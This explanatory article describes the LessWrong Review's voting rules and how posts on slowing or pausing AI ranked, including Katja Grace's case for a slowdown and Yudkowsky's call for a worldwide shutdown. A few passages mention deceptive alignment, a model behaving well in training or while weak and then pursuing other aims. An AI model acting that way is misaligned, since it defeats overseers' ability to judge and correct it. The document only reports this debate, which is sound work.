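# Posts on slowing or pausing AI in the LessWrong Reviews for 2022 and 2023

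## How the LessWrong Review works and what its votes measure

LessWrong is an internet forum about human rationality and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Much of the early argument over whether advanced AI might endanger humanity took place there. The site grew up around essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017. Since the winter of 2019, that team has held a yearly LessWrong Review, in which members write reassessments of posts at least a year old and vote on which mattered most.

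Several posts in the Reviews for 2022 and 2023 dealt with slowing AI down, which here includes making AI progress wait for evidence of safety. Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown came 4th among the posts of 2022. Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide, indefinite end to large training runs came 6th for 2023. Posts for and against responsible scaling policies finished between 152nd and 210th. Under such a policy, a company promises to train or deploy stronger models only if stated safety measures are in place. How far these rankings reflect voters' opinions of the proposals depends on the rules of the vote.

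On LessWrong's page about the Review, the team compares it to peer review, held late enough for the initial excitement over a post to fade and its flaws to surface. The Review produces a list of the year's best posts, but in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, team member Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2024), described that list and the incentives it creates for authors as only about half of the purpose. Arnold cared more about a side effect, which is that members spend two months arguing in public about how ideas fit together, and the vote is partly meant to give them something to argue about.

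### From nomination to final vote

Each Review is named after the year its posts were published, so the 2022 Review ran from December 2023 to the end of January 2024, and the 2023 Review began in December 2024. Both had the same three phases.

Nomination lasts two weeks. Members whose accounts are older than the year under review cast preliminary votes, and a post needs two of them to go further. Oliver Habryka (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, counted positive and negative votes alike. In the comments one side argued that a member who bothers to vote against a post is flagging something worth examining, and the other that plenty of posts are bad and nobody can review them all. For 2023 Raemon asked for two positive votes. (The 2022 rules also contain a slip. Habryka's announcement set the cut-off for accounts at January 2022, while his later post, *Vote in the LessWrong review!* (2024),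 put it at 2021, which looks like a line left over from the previous year.)

The next four weeks are for reviews. A review is a comment that evaluates one post, and anyone may write one, including the post's author. The team suggests that reviewers consider whether the claims are accurate, how the post affected their thinking and actions, and whether some part of it is testable. The organisers most want new information. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase*, singled out rebuttals of a key argument and specific accounts of how a post had helped someone.

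A post needs only one review to enter the final vote. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (Ben Pace, 2024) reports that 363 posts were open to review and 168 received at least one. The other 195, more than half, dropped out because nobody reviewed them, so a post's absence from the final ranking is poor evidence that members thought badly of it.

The final vote then runs for two weeks, on a page where voters must at least skim the reviews before finalizing each vote. The team treats the result as a strong indication of what belongs in the "Best of LessWrong" collection, but keeps some editorial discretion. The collection displays the top 50 posts of each year. The team also printed books for the first three Reviews, but Habryka stopped this because each set took four or five staff-months and lost money.

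### The ballot

A voter gives a post +1 for "good", +4 for "important" or +9 for "extremely important". Zero means no strong opinion, and negative votes come in the same three sizes. According to a comment on Raemon's *2020 Review: Final Voting* (2022), a −1 on the 2020 Review ballot stood for "Misleading, harmful or unimportant". The same vote could therefore mean that a voter thought a post was false or just trivial, which matters when interpreting a low rank.

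Every voter has 500 points to spend, and strong votes use disproportionately more of them. Raemon wrote that a vote of strength *n* uses (*n*² + *n*)/2 points. A vote of 1 therefore uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10 and a vote of 9 uses 45, the same figures that the organisers announced for 2022 and 2023. Per unit of strength, a +9 takes five times as many points as a +1. This system, a form of quadratic voting, is meant to get people to cast strong votes only where they care a good deal.

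Suppose a voter gives +9 to six posts (270 points), +4 to fifteen (150), +1 to sixty (60) and −4 to two (20). These votes use exactly the 500-point budget, so they all count in full. If the voter gives +9 to twelve posts instead of six and keeps the other votes the same, the total rises to 770 points, which is 1.54 times the budget. Voters may exceed the budget, but the system then weakens all their votes. It divides the points for each vote by 1.54 and converts the result back into a vote strength, so each +9 shrinks to about 7.2, each +4 to about 3.1 and each +1 to about 0.7.

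The points budget probably didn't constrain most voters much. The 333 voters in the 2022 Review cast 5,007 votes, or about fifteen each, and a ballot of eleven +9s and four +1s uses 499 points. A typical voter could therefore have rated most of the posts they voted on extremely important without a penalty. The quadratic cost does constrain the minority who vote on dozens of posts.

Voters can also vote tactically. Because only relative standing matters in a ranking, a voter can help a few favourites by giving −1 to everything else. A commenter on the 2020 ballot calculated that doing so across nearly all of that year's 122 posts would use about a quarter of the budget. With 168 posts, as in the 2022 Review, it would use about a third. Another commenter, replying to RobertM, worried that members who visit only for AI would vote down everything else, or the reverse. How many people did either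 is unknown, but a few −1 votes on a post are weak evidence that anyone disliked it.

### Turnout and weighting

| | 2022 Review | 2023 Review |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published that year | 5,330 | 6,264 |
| Posts nominated | 579 | 662 |
| Posts in the results table | 161, of 168 eligible | 214 |
| Voters | 333 | 408 |
| Reviewing | 227 reviews | 100 reviewers |
| Weighting of votes | triple for users with 1,000+ karma | multiplied by each user's strong-vote power |

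The reviewing figures are not comparable, because one counts reviews and the other counts people. Raemon (2025) wrote in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* that 209 posts had at least one review and a positive vote total, but the table below that statement has 214 rows. The last five rows may be posts whose totals were zero or negative. If so, they include the 210th post, which is one of the posts on responsible scaling policies. Ranks for 2023 are out of all 214 rows. Both results tables start numbering at 0, so a post numbered 3 came 4th.

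The 2023 Review had the larger electorate, with 408 voters. Raemon had asked everyone to vote on at least six posts, but only 161 people did. The other 247, about 60%, voted on five or fewer of the more than two hundred posts. The scores of posts low in the table presumably depended on who happened to have read them. Turnout fell in the 2024 Review. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026) reports 363 voters, of whom 135 voted on at least six posts.

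Through the 2022 Review, LessWrong tripled the weight of votes from users with 1,000 or more karma, the points that other readers give to a user's posts and comments. According to Pace's figures, 121 of the 333 voters in the 2022 Review had that much karma, and they cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. If their votes were about as strong as other people's before tripling, they held close to four-fifths of the total weight, so the 2022 ranking mostly reflects their judgement.

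Raemon disliked the jump at 1,000 karma, which gave more power than intended to people just above it and too little to those with a much longer record of good judgement. For the 2023 Review the team replaced it with a multiplier equal to each user's strong-vote power. LessWrong readers can give a post an ordinary vote or a strong one, and a strong vote counts for more the more karma the reader has. Each further step takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before, which limits the largest multipliers. Users reach about 6 fairly quickly, most long-term members have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14.

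In the 2023 Review, a voter with a multiplier of 14 had twice the weight of a voter with a multiplier of 7, while the old rule would have weighted them equally. A 4th place from 2022 and a 6th place from 2023 come from different electorates under different weights, so comparing them closely makes little sense. Outsiders also can't recalculate one year's ranking under the other year's rule, because Raemon published the 2023 votes only without their multipliers applied, to keep the ballot secret.

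Weighting can change which post ranks first. In the 2020 Review, the full electorate put a project for estimating Covid risk first, while voters with 1,000 or more karma preferred a draft report on AI timelines. The rest of the top ten was almost the same in both rankings.

### Reading a rank

After the first Review, Pace examined how precise its rankings were in *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020). Only 59 people had voted, with a median of 17 votes per post, and a few moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places. Pace trusted the ranking to within roughly ten positions and thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top could have ended up much lower. The later Reviews had several times as many voters, which should reduce the noise, although nobody seems to have repeated the analysis. By Pace's standard, the gaps between 4th and 6th and between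 152nd and 158th are too small to be meaningful, but the gap between 6th and 152nd is real.

The ranking measures something other than first-day popularity. In *2019 Review: Voting Results!* (2021), Habryka reported little correlation between Review votes and karma in the first two years, and treated this as a check on whether the Review was worth the effort. He may have slightly understated the correlation, since a reader calculated it for the first Review as 0.355, or 0.425 without one unusual post. Still, a list sorted by karma would have looked quite different.

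It is less clear what voters mean by a +9. Raemon's guidance for 2023 described such a vote as "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". A month later, in *Last week of the discussion phase* (2025), Raemon asked which posts newcomers should be encouraged to read, and distinguished this from which posts people like. Voters also have their own criteria. When the team briefly renamed its collection of winners "The LeastWrong", commenters objected that the name implied a judgement of accuracy. One commenter pointed out that voters also reward originality and depth, and often think highly of a post that would be important if true.

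A high rank in the Review is weak evidence that voters agreed with a post, as the top of the 2022 table shows. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long argument that humanity is on course to be killed by AI, came 1st. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed a good part of that argument, came 3rd. Voters could think both posts important without deciding who was right. Similarly, a +9 for a post about a pause, meaning a halt to training more powerful systems, was not a vote for a pause, because the ballot had no place to record support for a policy.

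The voters were a few hundred people who already had LessWrong accounts and chose to take part, and most had been reading about AI risk for years. A high rank is therefore decent evidence that a post stayed important to committed members of the forum a year or more after it appeared, but very weak evidence of what AI researchers or the public think about slowing AI.

In February 2024, *New LessWrong review winner UI* announced prediction markets on whether each post with over 100 karma would reach the top fifty of its year. The markets run on Manifold, which uses play money, and a post's karma turns gold when its market puts its chances above 50%. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* explains that a bot opens each market at 14%, which is about the base rate, since 364 posts from 2024 had reached 100 karma and there are about 50 places. Human traders never traded in many of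 these markets, even those for obituaries and April Fools' jokes that clearly had no chance, so a price still at 14% usually means that no trader has assessed the post.

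## The 2022 Review: Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown

By late 2022, some of the people who feared that advanced AI would wipe out humanity had spent fifteen years on technical alignment, trying to make powerful AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some had even hoped to build a benevolent superintelligence before anyone built a deadly one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December, Grace (2022) asked why so few of them had considered trying to stop people from building the deadly one. The usual answer was that this would take too much coordination. Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found this modesty odd in people who put so much effort into overcoming enormous technical obstacles. She thought it far from obvious that the political obstacles were larger.

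AI Impacts (2022) described the post as a reply to "18 or so reasons" for dismissing a slowdown out of hand. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research down, but thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think for a while before rejecting the idea.

In the post, "slowing down" includes slower AI progress in general, for instance because funding falls, and moving people and money from riskier work to safer work. It also includes halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident that they are safe, possibly forever. Grace suspected that the phrase made people think of terrorism or a utopian world treaty, and listed more ordinary measures such as persuading funders, restricting the supply of chips, publishing less and agreeing on precautions in advance.

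### Restraint and coordination without a world government

Grace listed technologies that concerns about safety or ethics appear to have slowed drastically, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. The list was her answer to many people's assumption that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Researchers working on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, then wrote guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic incentives to develop a technology can also be weak even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

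These examples are good evidence that restraint is common, but they don't show that it is wise. If a strep vaccine could have prevented even a fraction of those deaths, the ban was a terrible mistake. The list is also weakest on military technology, the closest comparison to AI. Grace included nuclear and biological weapons but wondered whether they simply aren't very useful.

On coordination, Grace argued that people often end up behaving alike without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody benefits from it. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would look strange. Norms about acceptable speech spread because people punish violations, and sometimes punish those who fail to punish. If AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, building it is like eating sand, and accurate information might be enough to deter most people.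 If the danger is less clear, stigma or similar local laws in many countries might still reduce dangerous research.

Much of this depends on whether people can be persuaded. Grace's evidence came partly from a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, and partly from conversations with taxi drivers, a therapist and a makeup artist. A review on LessWrong's page for 2022 appears to be Marius Hobbhahn's reassessment of his own post about discussing AI safety with more than 100 academics. By then he had also talked to lawmakers and journalists, and found people much more receptive than before, but he guessed that fewer than one in ten changed what they did. Persuading people may be easier than Grace's critics thought, but getting them to act may still be a long way off.

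Grace was still pressing the point in April 2026, asking in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) what exactly makes coordination so difficult, given that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

### The race games

The most common objection to a slowdown is that someone less careful will build advanced AI first. Grace replied with simple games in which two sides each decide whether to build it.

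In an ordinary arms race, building uses up 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. A lone builder therefore gains 9 and the other side loses 10. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Building is better whatever the other side does, although both would prefer neither building to both building.

If building is certain to destroy everything, everyone loses 10 when anybody builds, and each builder also loses the usual 1. A side that expects its rival to build will lose 10 by abstaining and 11 by building too, so it has no reason to race.

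Grace's third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of doom, which costs everyone 10. Otherwise the arms race plays out as before. The expected payoffs are:

| | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | A: −6, B: −6 | A: −1, B: −10 |
| **A abstains** | A: −10, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If both sides build AI, each loses 1 by building and has an even chance of losing another 10, for an expected payoff of −6. If only one side builds, it loses 1 by building and has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, for an expected payoff of −1. The side that abstains then loses 10 either way, through conquest or extinction. Each side therefore does best by building if the other builds and abstaining if the other abstains.

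Grace noted that the game becomes an arms race again when doom is very unlikely, and becomes the suicidal version when doom is very likely. She didn't give the thresholds, but they can be calculated from her payoffs. Let *p* be the chance of doom if anyone builds.

- If the other side abstains, building yields 9 − 20*p* and abstaining yields 0, so building is better when *p* is below 45%.
- If the other side builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and abstaining yields −10, so building is better when *p* is below 90%.

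A side should therefore always build below 45%, copy its rival between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%.

In the middle range, whether a side should build depends largely on how much it trusts its rival. The same payoffs imply that at a 50% chance of doom, a side should build if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 50% at a 60% chance of doom, and to 80% at a 75% chance. Just above the lower end of the range, a little suspicion is enough to restart the race.

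The median researcher's estimate of 5–10% is far below 45%, so on these numbers a typical researcher would be in an arms race. But the game's payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to a rival, which few people believe. If extinction costs 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold drops to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. A LessWrong commenter objected that the payoffs leave out how much policymakers and researchers expect to gain from AI. If every builder who survives gains an extra 10 from the technology, the thresholds rise to about 63% and 95%.

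Grace admitted that the parameters were made up, and claimed only that it is "very non-obvious" that the world is in or near an arms race. The games support that claim, but they can't show which game the world is in, because plausible changes to the payoffs change the answer a lot.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which you and a rival each divide your effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, AI without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is slightly more likely to waste a good outcome, does no safety work and benefits from half of yours. Putting all your effort into safety cuts your chance of winning from 50% to zero, but it is still the best choice because it gets the likely winner halfway to safety.

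Grace presented this as a case where people would intuitively race, but the rival in the example is only slightly worse than you, so losing matters little. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe in itself would use different numbers, and Grace agreed that the result is sensitive to them.

### Objections to the post

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that slowing down could make a later takeover by a misaligned AI easier because of overhangs. If developers stopped training larger models for five years while chips kept getting cheaper and researchers kept finding better methods, they could use all of that progress at once when training resumed, and capabilities might jump further than in any single year of steady work. Grace lists a similar objection, that fast work now may make progress smoother or force it to be slower later.

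How much an overhang matters depends on what slows down. If large training runs stop but chip production continues, spare compute builds up. Less builds up if the supply of chips is reduced, which Grace also suggests. The overhang objection is therefore stronger against a temporary pause on training than against slowing down in general.

Others doubted that "slowing down" was a single idea. peterhartree (2022), in *Katja Grace*, shared the post on the EA Forum. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, responded that he agreed with many of its points but thought the title didn't fit them. He argued that moving researchers into safety, limiting access to compute, restraining deployment and raising the alarm were different things, and that some were already happening. He would have reserved the phrase for slowing improvements in AI capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys them,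 and he agreed that few people worked on that.

Another reader replied that restraining deployment would also slow capabilities by reducing funding. Brundage answered that cheaper compute had mostly come from general progress in semiconductors and video games, and that investment in the leading labs was only loosely tied to deploying their strongest models. He added that this might be changing as data centres brought in more of Nvidia's revenue.

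Grace had anticipated part of this complaint. She concedes that people were already working on some kinds of slowdown under other names, and says that the missing part was an open attempt to slow AI now. But her definition is so broad that a reader can agree with the whole post and support nothing stronger than more careful publication, which is one more reason not to treat the post's high rank as support for a pause.

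Another objection is that calling for a slowdown would betray friends in AI companies, whose goodwill matters for safety. Grace quoted the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts at regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. She also cited Yudkowsky's earlier worry that spreading fear would alienate the top labs. Grace replied that researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many already think the risk is serious. If they would retaliate, she argued, people should call that a risk of punishment instead of calling caution a betrayal. She added that people outside the AI safety community can campaign for slower progress too.

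The same reasoning applies to countries. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to accept. But few people who worry about China would agree that the United States is that willing.

### What the reviewers wrote

The reviewing phase began in December 2023. By then an open letter had called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky had argued in TIME for a shutdown, and people were publicly debating whether to slow AI. Reviewers could judge Grace's post partly by what had happened since she published it.

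The most substantial review, apparently by Oliver Habryka, ranked the post among the most important of the year. The reviewer guessed that it had been very influential, because around the time it appeared many people, including him, began to treat slowing AI down as a goal. He thought most of its arguments were good. He had been hesitant about an early draft, and believed that events had partly justified his hesitation.

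He disliked how people had gone about it. Technological progress has driven most of humanity's success, he argued, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually strong reason. Extinction might be one. But the arguments he saw winning support concerned lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. Anyone who accepts those as grounds for a halt would have to oppose a large share of all technology. He thought it was probably sensible to form alliances with people who hold such views, but found it hard to do so without absorbing their beliefs.

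This criticism concerns a point in the post that Grace found encouraging. Discussing speech norms, she observed that social punishment can sustain a norm even when very few people accept the reasons for it. That is an advantage for someone who mainly wants to reduce dangerous research, but Habryka worries that a movement built this way can no longer tell good reasons from bad ones and would have trouble knowing which technologies to leave alone.

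Another commenter recalled telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would help to make a certain kind of research "really cringe". The commenter had forgotten whether this was AI capabilities research or gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. As the commenter remembered it, Yudkowsky replied that human psychology doesn't work that way. The commenter had come to disagree, because genetically engineering humans could easily have seemed exciting but happens to be embarrassing in our culture. This supports Grace's view of stigma, although one example can't show that anyone knows how to create stigma on purpose.

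In a third contribution, the reviewer calls the review trivial and says it was written so that people could vote on the post. The post already had one substantial review, so this one wasn't strictly necessary.

### The result and two related posts

Grace's post came 4th in LessWrong's table of 161 posts. The three posts above it were Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", his "Death With Dignity", which argued that humanity would probably not survive and should at least improve its odds, and Paul Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin". Yudkowsky's two posts may have helped Grace's, because a delay looks more attractive to readers who have less hope for alignment. Voters also put Grace's collection of counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk in 18th place, so they evidently valued her writing on both sides of the question.

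"What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", by the user lc, came 29th. It appeared earlier in 2022, and Grace cites lc's remark that the subject was close to taboo. lc drew an analogy with Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also presses allies for sanctions, sabotages facilities and encourages scientists to defect, because each year of delay is valuable even if Iran eventually gets the bomb. lc argued that people who think alignment is nearly hopeless should reason similarly and use nonviolent means to try to persuade leading AI researchers to stop.

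lc had tried this on EleutherAI, a collective that was releasing large language models openly. After an hour of polite argument on its chat server, some members admitted to an unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work. The group later took up more alignment research, though lc wasn't sure how much the conversation had contributed, and the group had already mentioned such plans.

Commenters raised two serious objections. Persuasion works best on researchers who already worry about safety, so it might leave the field to those who don't. And Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers, while AI labs can recruit from a huge pool. lc answered that only a few labs were making the crucial advances, but conceded that the strategy would fail if compute ever became the only obstacle.

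One reviewer gave lc's post a +4, called it "blindingly obvious" and credited it with opening the debate before Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Another reviewer wrote mainly because they were surprised that a post with nearly 650 karma had no review yet.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made a more diplomatic proposal in *AI coordination needs clear wins*, which came 127th. Hubinger (2022) argued that people who wanted AI labs to cooperate were wrong to save their influence for a crisis, because influence grows with success and shrinks with failure. American presidents, for example, gain influence when they get laws through Congress. Hubinger therefore recommended starting with small, clear agreements and working up to larger ones. In a follow-up, Hubinger suggested that labs commit to monitoring their models for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while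 pursuing other aims, but did not ask for the commitment to be legally binding.

The comments on Hubinger's post suggest there was little to build on. One reader could recall only one big success, a 2015 open letter on research priorities with more than 8,000 signatures. The only reviewer disagreed with the post's conclusion but valued its arguments as a reference. The post's low rank may be due as much to its brevity as to disagreement, since it is only a few paragraphs long and leaves its concrete proposal for later.

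### Two remarks on other posts

Two reviews of posts that weren't mainly about restraint raise harder problems for it. One, most likely of "Revisiting algorithmic progress" (78th), points out on LessWrong's reviews page that better algorithms had contributed about as much to AI progress as more compute and data, and much more on harder tasks. Proposals for a pause nearly always target only the largest training runs. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year (an invented figure), after five years a training run under a fixed limit could match a run 32 times larger from the start of that period. A limit on compute would have to keep falling to keep capabilities from growing.

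In the other remark, the reviewer observed that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, and asked why governments would do better with AI. It probably belongs to *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, by Andrew Critch, which came 88th. Critch criticised the idea that a careful team should build safe AI first and use it to forcibly shut down every other project. In *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a thread under the post, a participant addressed as John defended that plan as far more likely to succeed than getting the major governments to act together. Another participant suggested campaigning for a gain-of-function ban first, as lower-stakes practice for AI.

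Gain-of-function research is a better test of Grace's optimism than sand or Victorian clothes, because the danger is well known and some scientists still want to do the work. But it is only one case, and her list includes several technologies that the world did restrain. The reviewer also made a partial concession, "given how the past year has gone".

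## The 2023 Review: Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on 29 March that he respected the people who signed and that six months would be better than nothing. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

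### The argument in TIME

The letter was about AI that can compete with humans. Yudkowsky thought the real danger would come from AI smarter than humans, and that a lab might build one without noticing. His premise was that if anyone builds such an AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He argued that the AI wouldn't have to hate anyone for this to happen, because nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and a far more capable system that didn't care would use the world's matter, including human bodies, for something else. Engineers couldn't learn from this failure as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

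AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. A six-month pause would cover less than 2% of those 30 years. He also saw no plan that a short pause would help. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

He therefore wanted governments to ban new large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for themselves or their militaries. He would have liked to exempt AIs trained only for biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated anything. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement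 built a cluster, he wanted its members to be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

The falling cap addresses the point about better algorithms from the 2022 reviews, but it would be hard to enforce over a 30-year wait. At the same invented rate of improvement, with the computing power needed for a given result halving every year, the cap would have to fall by a factor of about a billion. A cap of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, would end up near 10¹⁶, which a single graphics card can perform in minutes. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if nobody could test them on large models, but inspecting big data centers would still eventually not be enough to enforce the cap.

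Yudkowsky thinks doom is likely enough that the players in Grace's games would stop racing, and he called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. But governments would stop racing for this reason only if they shared his estimate.

### Two postings on LessWrong

The article appeared on LessWrong twice. On 29 March the user jacquesthibs posted *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a link to the article with selected quotations. That post drew 294 points and 297 comments. The site's administrators later posted the full text under Yudkowsky's name, with his agreement, because the original was paywalled in some countries and full of advertisements. The Review's results table lists Yudkowsky as the author, so members evidently voted on the second post, although much of the debate had taken place under the first.

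The second posting dates from 31 March or later, because it includes two notes that Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter on 30 and 31 March in response to critics. In it, a moderator also asks readers to discuss whether a high risk would justify the shutdown he calls for, and to take arguments about the basics of AI risk elsewhere. One reader worried that members would mistake disagreement with Yudkowsky for ignorance. Because of the moderator's request, the comments there are a poor guide to how many readers rejected his premise.

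### Was it a call for violence?

In the comments on the link post, one reader denied that the passage about airstrikes was a call for violence, arguing that treaties with clear limits and known penalties generally make war less likely. Another replied that the bombs would fall on a country that had never signed the treaty, which made this a threat rather than enforcement of an agreement. A third compared the passage to calling for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

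In his notes, Yudkowsky answered that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had openly stated how far enforcement might have to go so that honest critics could argue it was too far. He thought people normally use "violence" for unlawful force, and that the distinction matters even though lawful force can be wrong. He also denied having proposed a nuclear first strike. He had proposed destroying the data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted this announced well in advance because he believed unclear threats had helped start both world wars.

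He conceded that treaties usually bind only their members and that his proposal was extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A reader on the EA Forum added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another reader pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore of little help with Russia, Yudkowsky's own example, because the threat of a strike is much easier to believe against a small country than against a nuclear power.

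### Was he too certain?

Yudkowsky wrote that if AI development goes ahead, "everyone will die". One critic replied that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support saying this without expressing uncertainty. The critic also objected to a passage about an email Yudkowsky's partner wrote after a girl named Nina lost a baby tooth. Yudkowsky described this kind of grief, over whether a child would live to grow up, as "the insider conversation", but the critic thought it reflected the extreme end of insider opinion.

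A defender asked whether the critic would demand the same caveats from companies and politicians who talk as if everyone will still be alive after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't make the claim more certain. The defender also agreed that some caveats would have improved the article, if both sides had to give them.

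Another reader recalled Evan Hubinger's argument that if capabilities were so far ahead of alignment, GPT-4 should have been less aligned than GPT-3, whereas OpenAI reported the opposite. Someone replied that a system may behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. That is possible, so GPT-4's good behavior is only weak reassurance. But a danger that stays hidden until it is too late is also hard to demonstrate in advance, so the reply justifies caution more than certainty about the danger.

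### How much risk would justify a shutdown?

Supporting the policy doesn't require certainty that AI will cause extinction. One reader compared AI to flying. If a passenger gains 10 units from a flight and would lose 1,000 by dying, the flight is worth taking only when the chance of dying is below about 1%. The reader argued that, by the same reasoning, anyone who puts the risk of extinction above 1% should want to slow AI down.

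The comparison leaves out the harm of staying on the ground. A commenter who put the risk at around 1% feared that restrictions would delay life-extending medicine by years or decades, and that hundreds of millions or even billions of people would die as a result. Another replied that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research.

Counting only people alive today, a moratorium that removed the whole risk of extinction would save roughly 80 million expected lives if the risk is 1%, 800 million if it is 10% and 4 billion if it is 50%. Given the sceptic's own estimate of the downsides, a moratorium would not be worthwhile at 1%, would be hard to judge at 10% and would probably be worthwhile at 50%. Counting future generations would make the case for it much stronger. But the calculation leaves out the risk of war and assumes that the moratorium works. An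 EA Forum reader who put the risk of extinction below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane", mainly because bombing Chinese data centers could start a nuclear war. At 10%, then, the case for a moratorium depends less on the size of the extinction risk than on whether the treaty would hold without fighting.

### Did bluntness help?

Some readers expected the article to alienate people who were sympathetic to AI safety but wanted to use AI to improve the world. One reader cited a novel by Sten Nadolny in which a passenger must quickly convince a stewardess that the pilot is about to make a fatal mistake, but realises he has to speak slowly so that she won't dismiss him as hysterical. The reader argued that if AI is dangerous enough to risk nuclear war over, it is worth taking more care over how people react to talk of nuclear war.

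Defenders answered that Yudkowsky had tried subtler approaches for years, that more moderate writers could now turn his position into something easier to accept, and that the article had already come up at a White House press briefing. One reader sent it to four friends outside the field. The first thought slowing AI drastically was sensible, and the second favored safeguards but found the article overwrought.

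Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later adopted a similar approach. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argued that publicly discussing even unpopular measures makes regulation more likely. The examples of the four friends and the press briefing show that Yudkowsky's article drew attention, but not whether it made a moratorium more likely.

### One review and a reply

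Only one review on LessWrong's page for 2023 is clearly about the article, and it barely assesses the argument. The unnamed reviewer treats the article as a milestone in MIRI's move from technical research to policy. In 2022, Yudkowsky had told people who hoped to regulate AGI that they should first try to ban gain-of-function research, as an easier case. A year later, he was proposing a worldwide moratorium. The reviewer ends by asking how everyone could have reached that point sooner.

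Yudkowsky replied that the reviewer had misunderstood his earlier position. He said he had been arguing against people who thought there was no doom because policy would solve the problem. He was still not very optimistic about policy, but wrote, "There is just nothing else left." The reviewer answered that the person Yudkowsky had been arguing with in 2022 had said only that the chance of success was above 50% if people seriously tried policy, which is a weaker claim than "no doom".

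MIRI did change its objectives in 2023, according to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), making an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI one of them. But the review gives almost no evidence about whether the article's reasoning held up, and nobody used the 2023 Review to examine the moratorium in detail.

### The result and the posts around it

The article ranks 6th of 214 in LessWrong's final table, one place below the "Statement on AI Extinction" of May 2023. The Statement is a single sentence saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of leading AI companies. It proposes no policy, which helps explain how company leaders and their critics could both sign it. A reviewer who had signed it called it the most important statement on AI risk so far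 and reported showing it in most talks to officials and business leaders.

Two other posts made demands of the companies directly. "Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI", by peterbarnett, came 37th. It seems to have received only one review, an admittedly perfunctory one written to get the post into the final vote. The reviewer thought a responsible company shouldn't pause on its own but should publicly discuss the risks and what it would do in different circumstances, and complained that none had done so.

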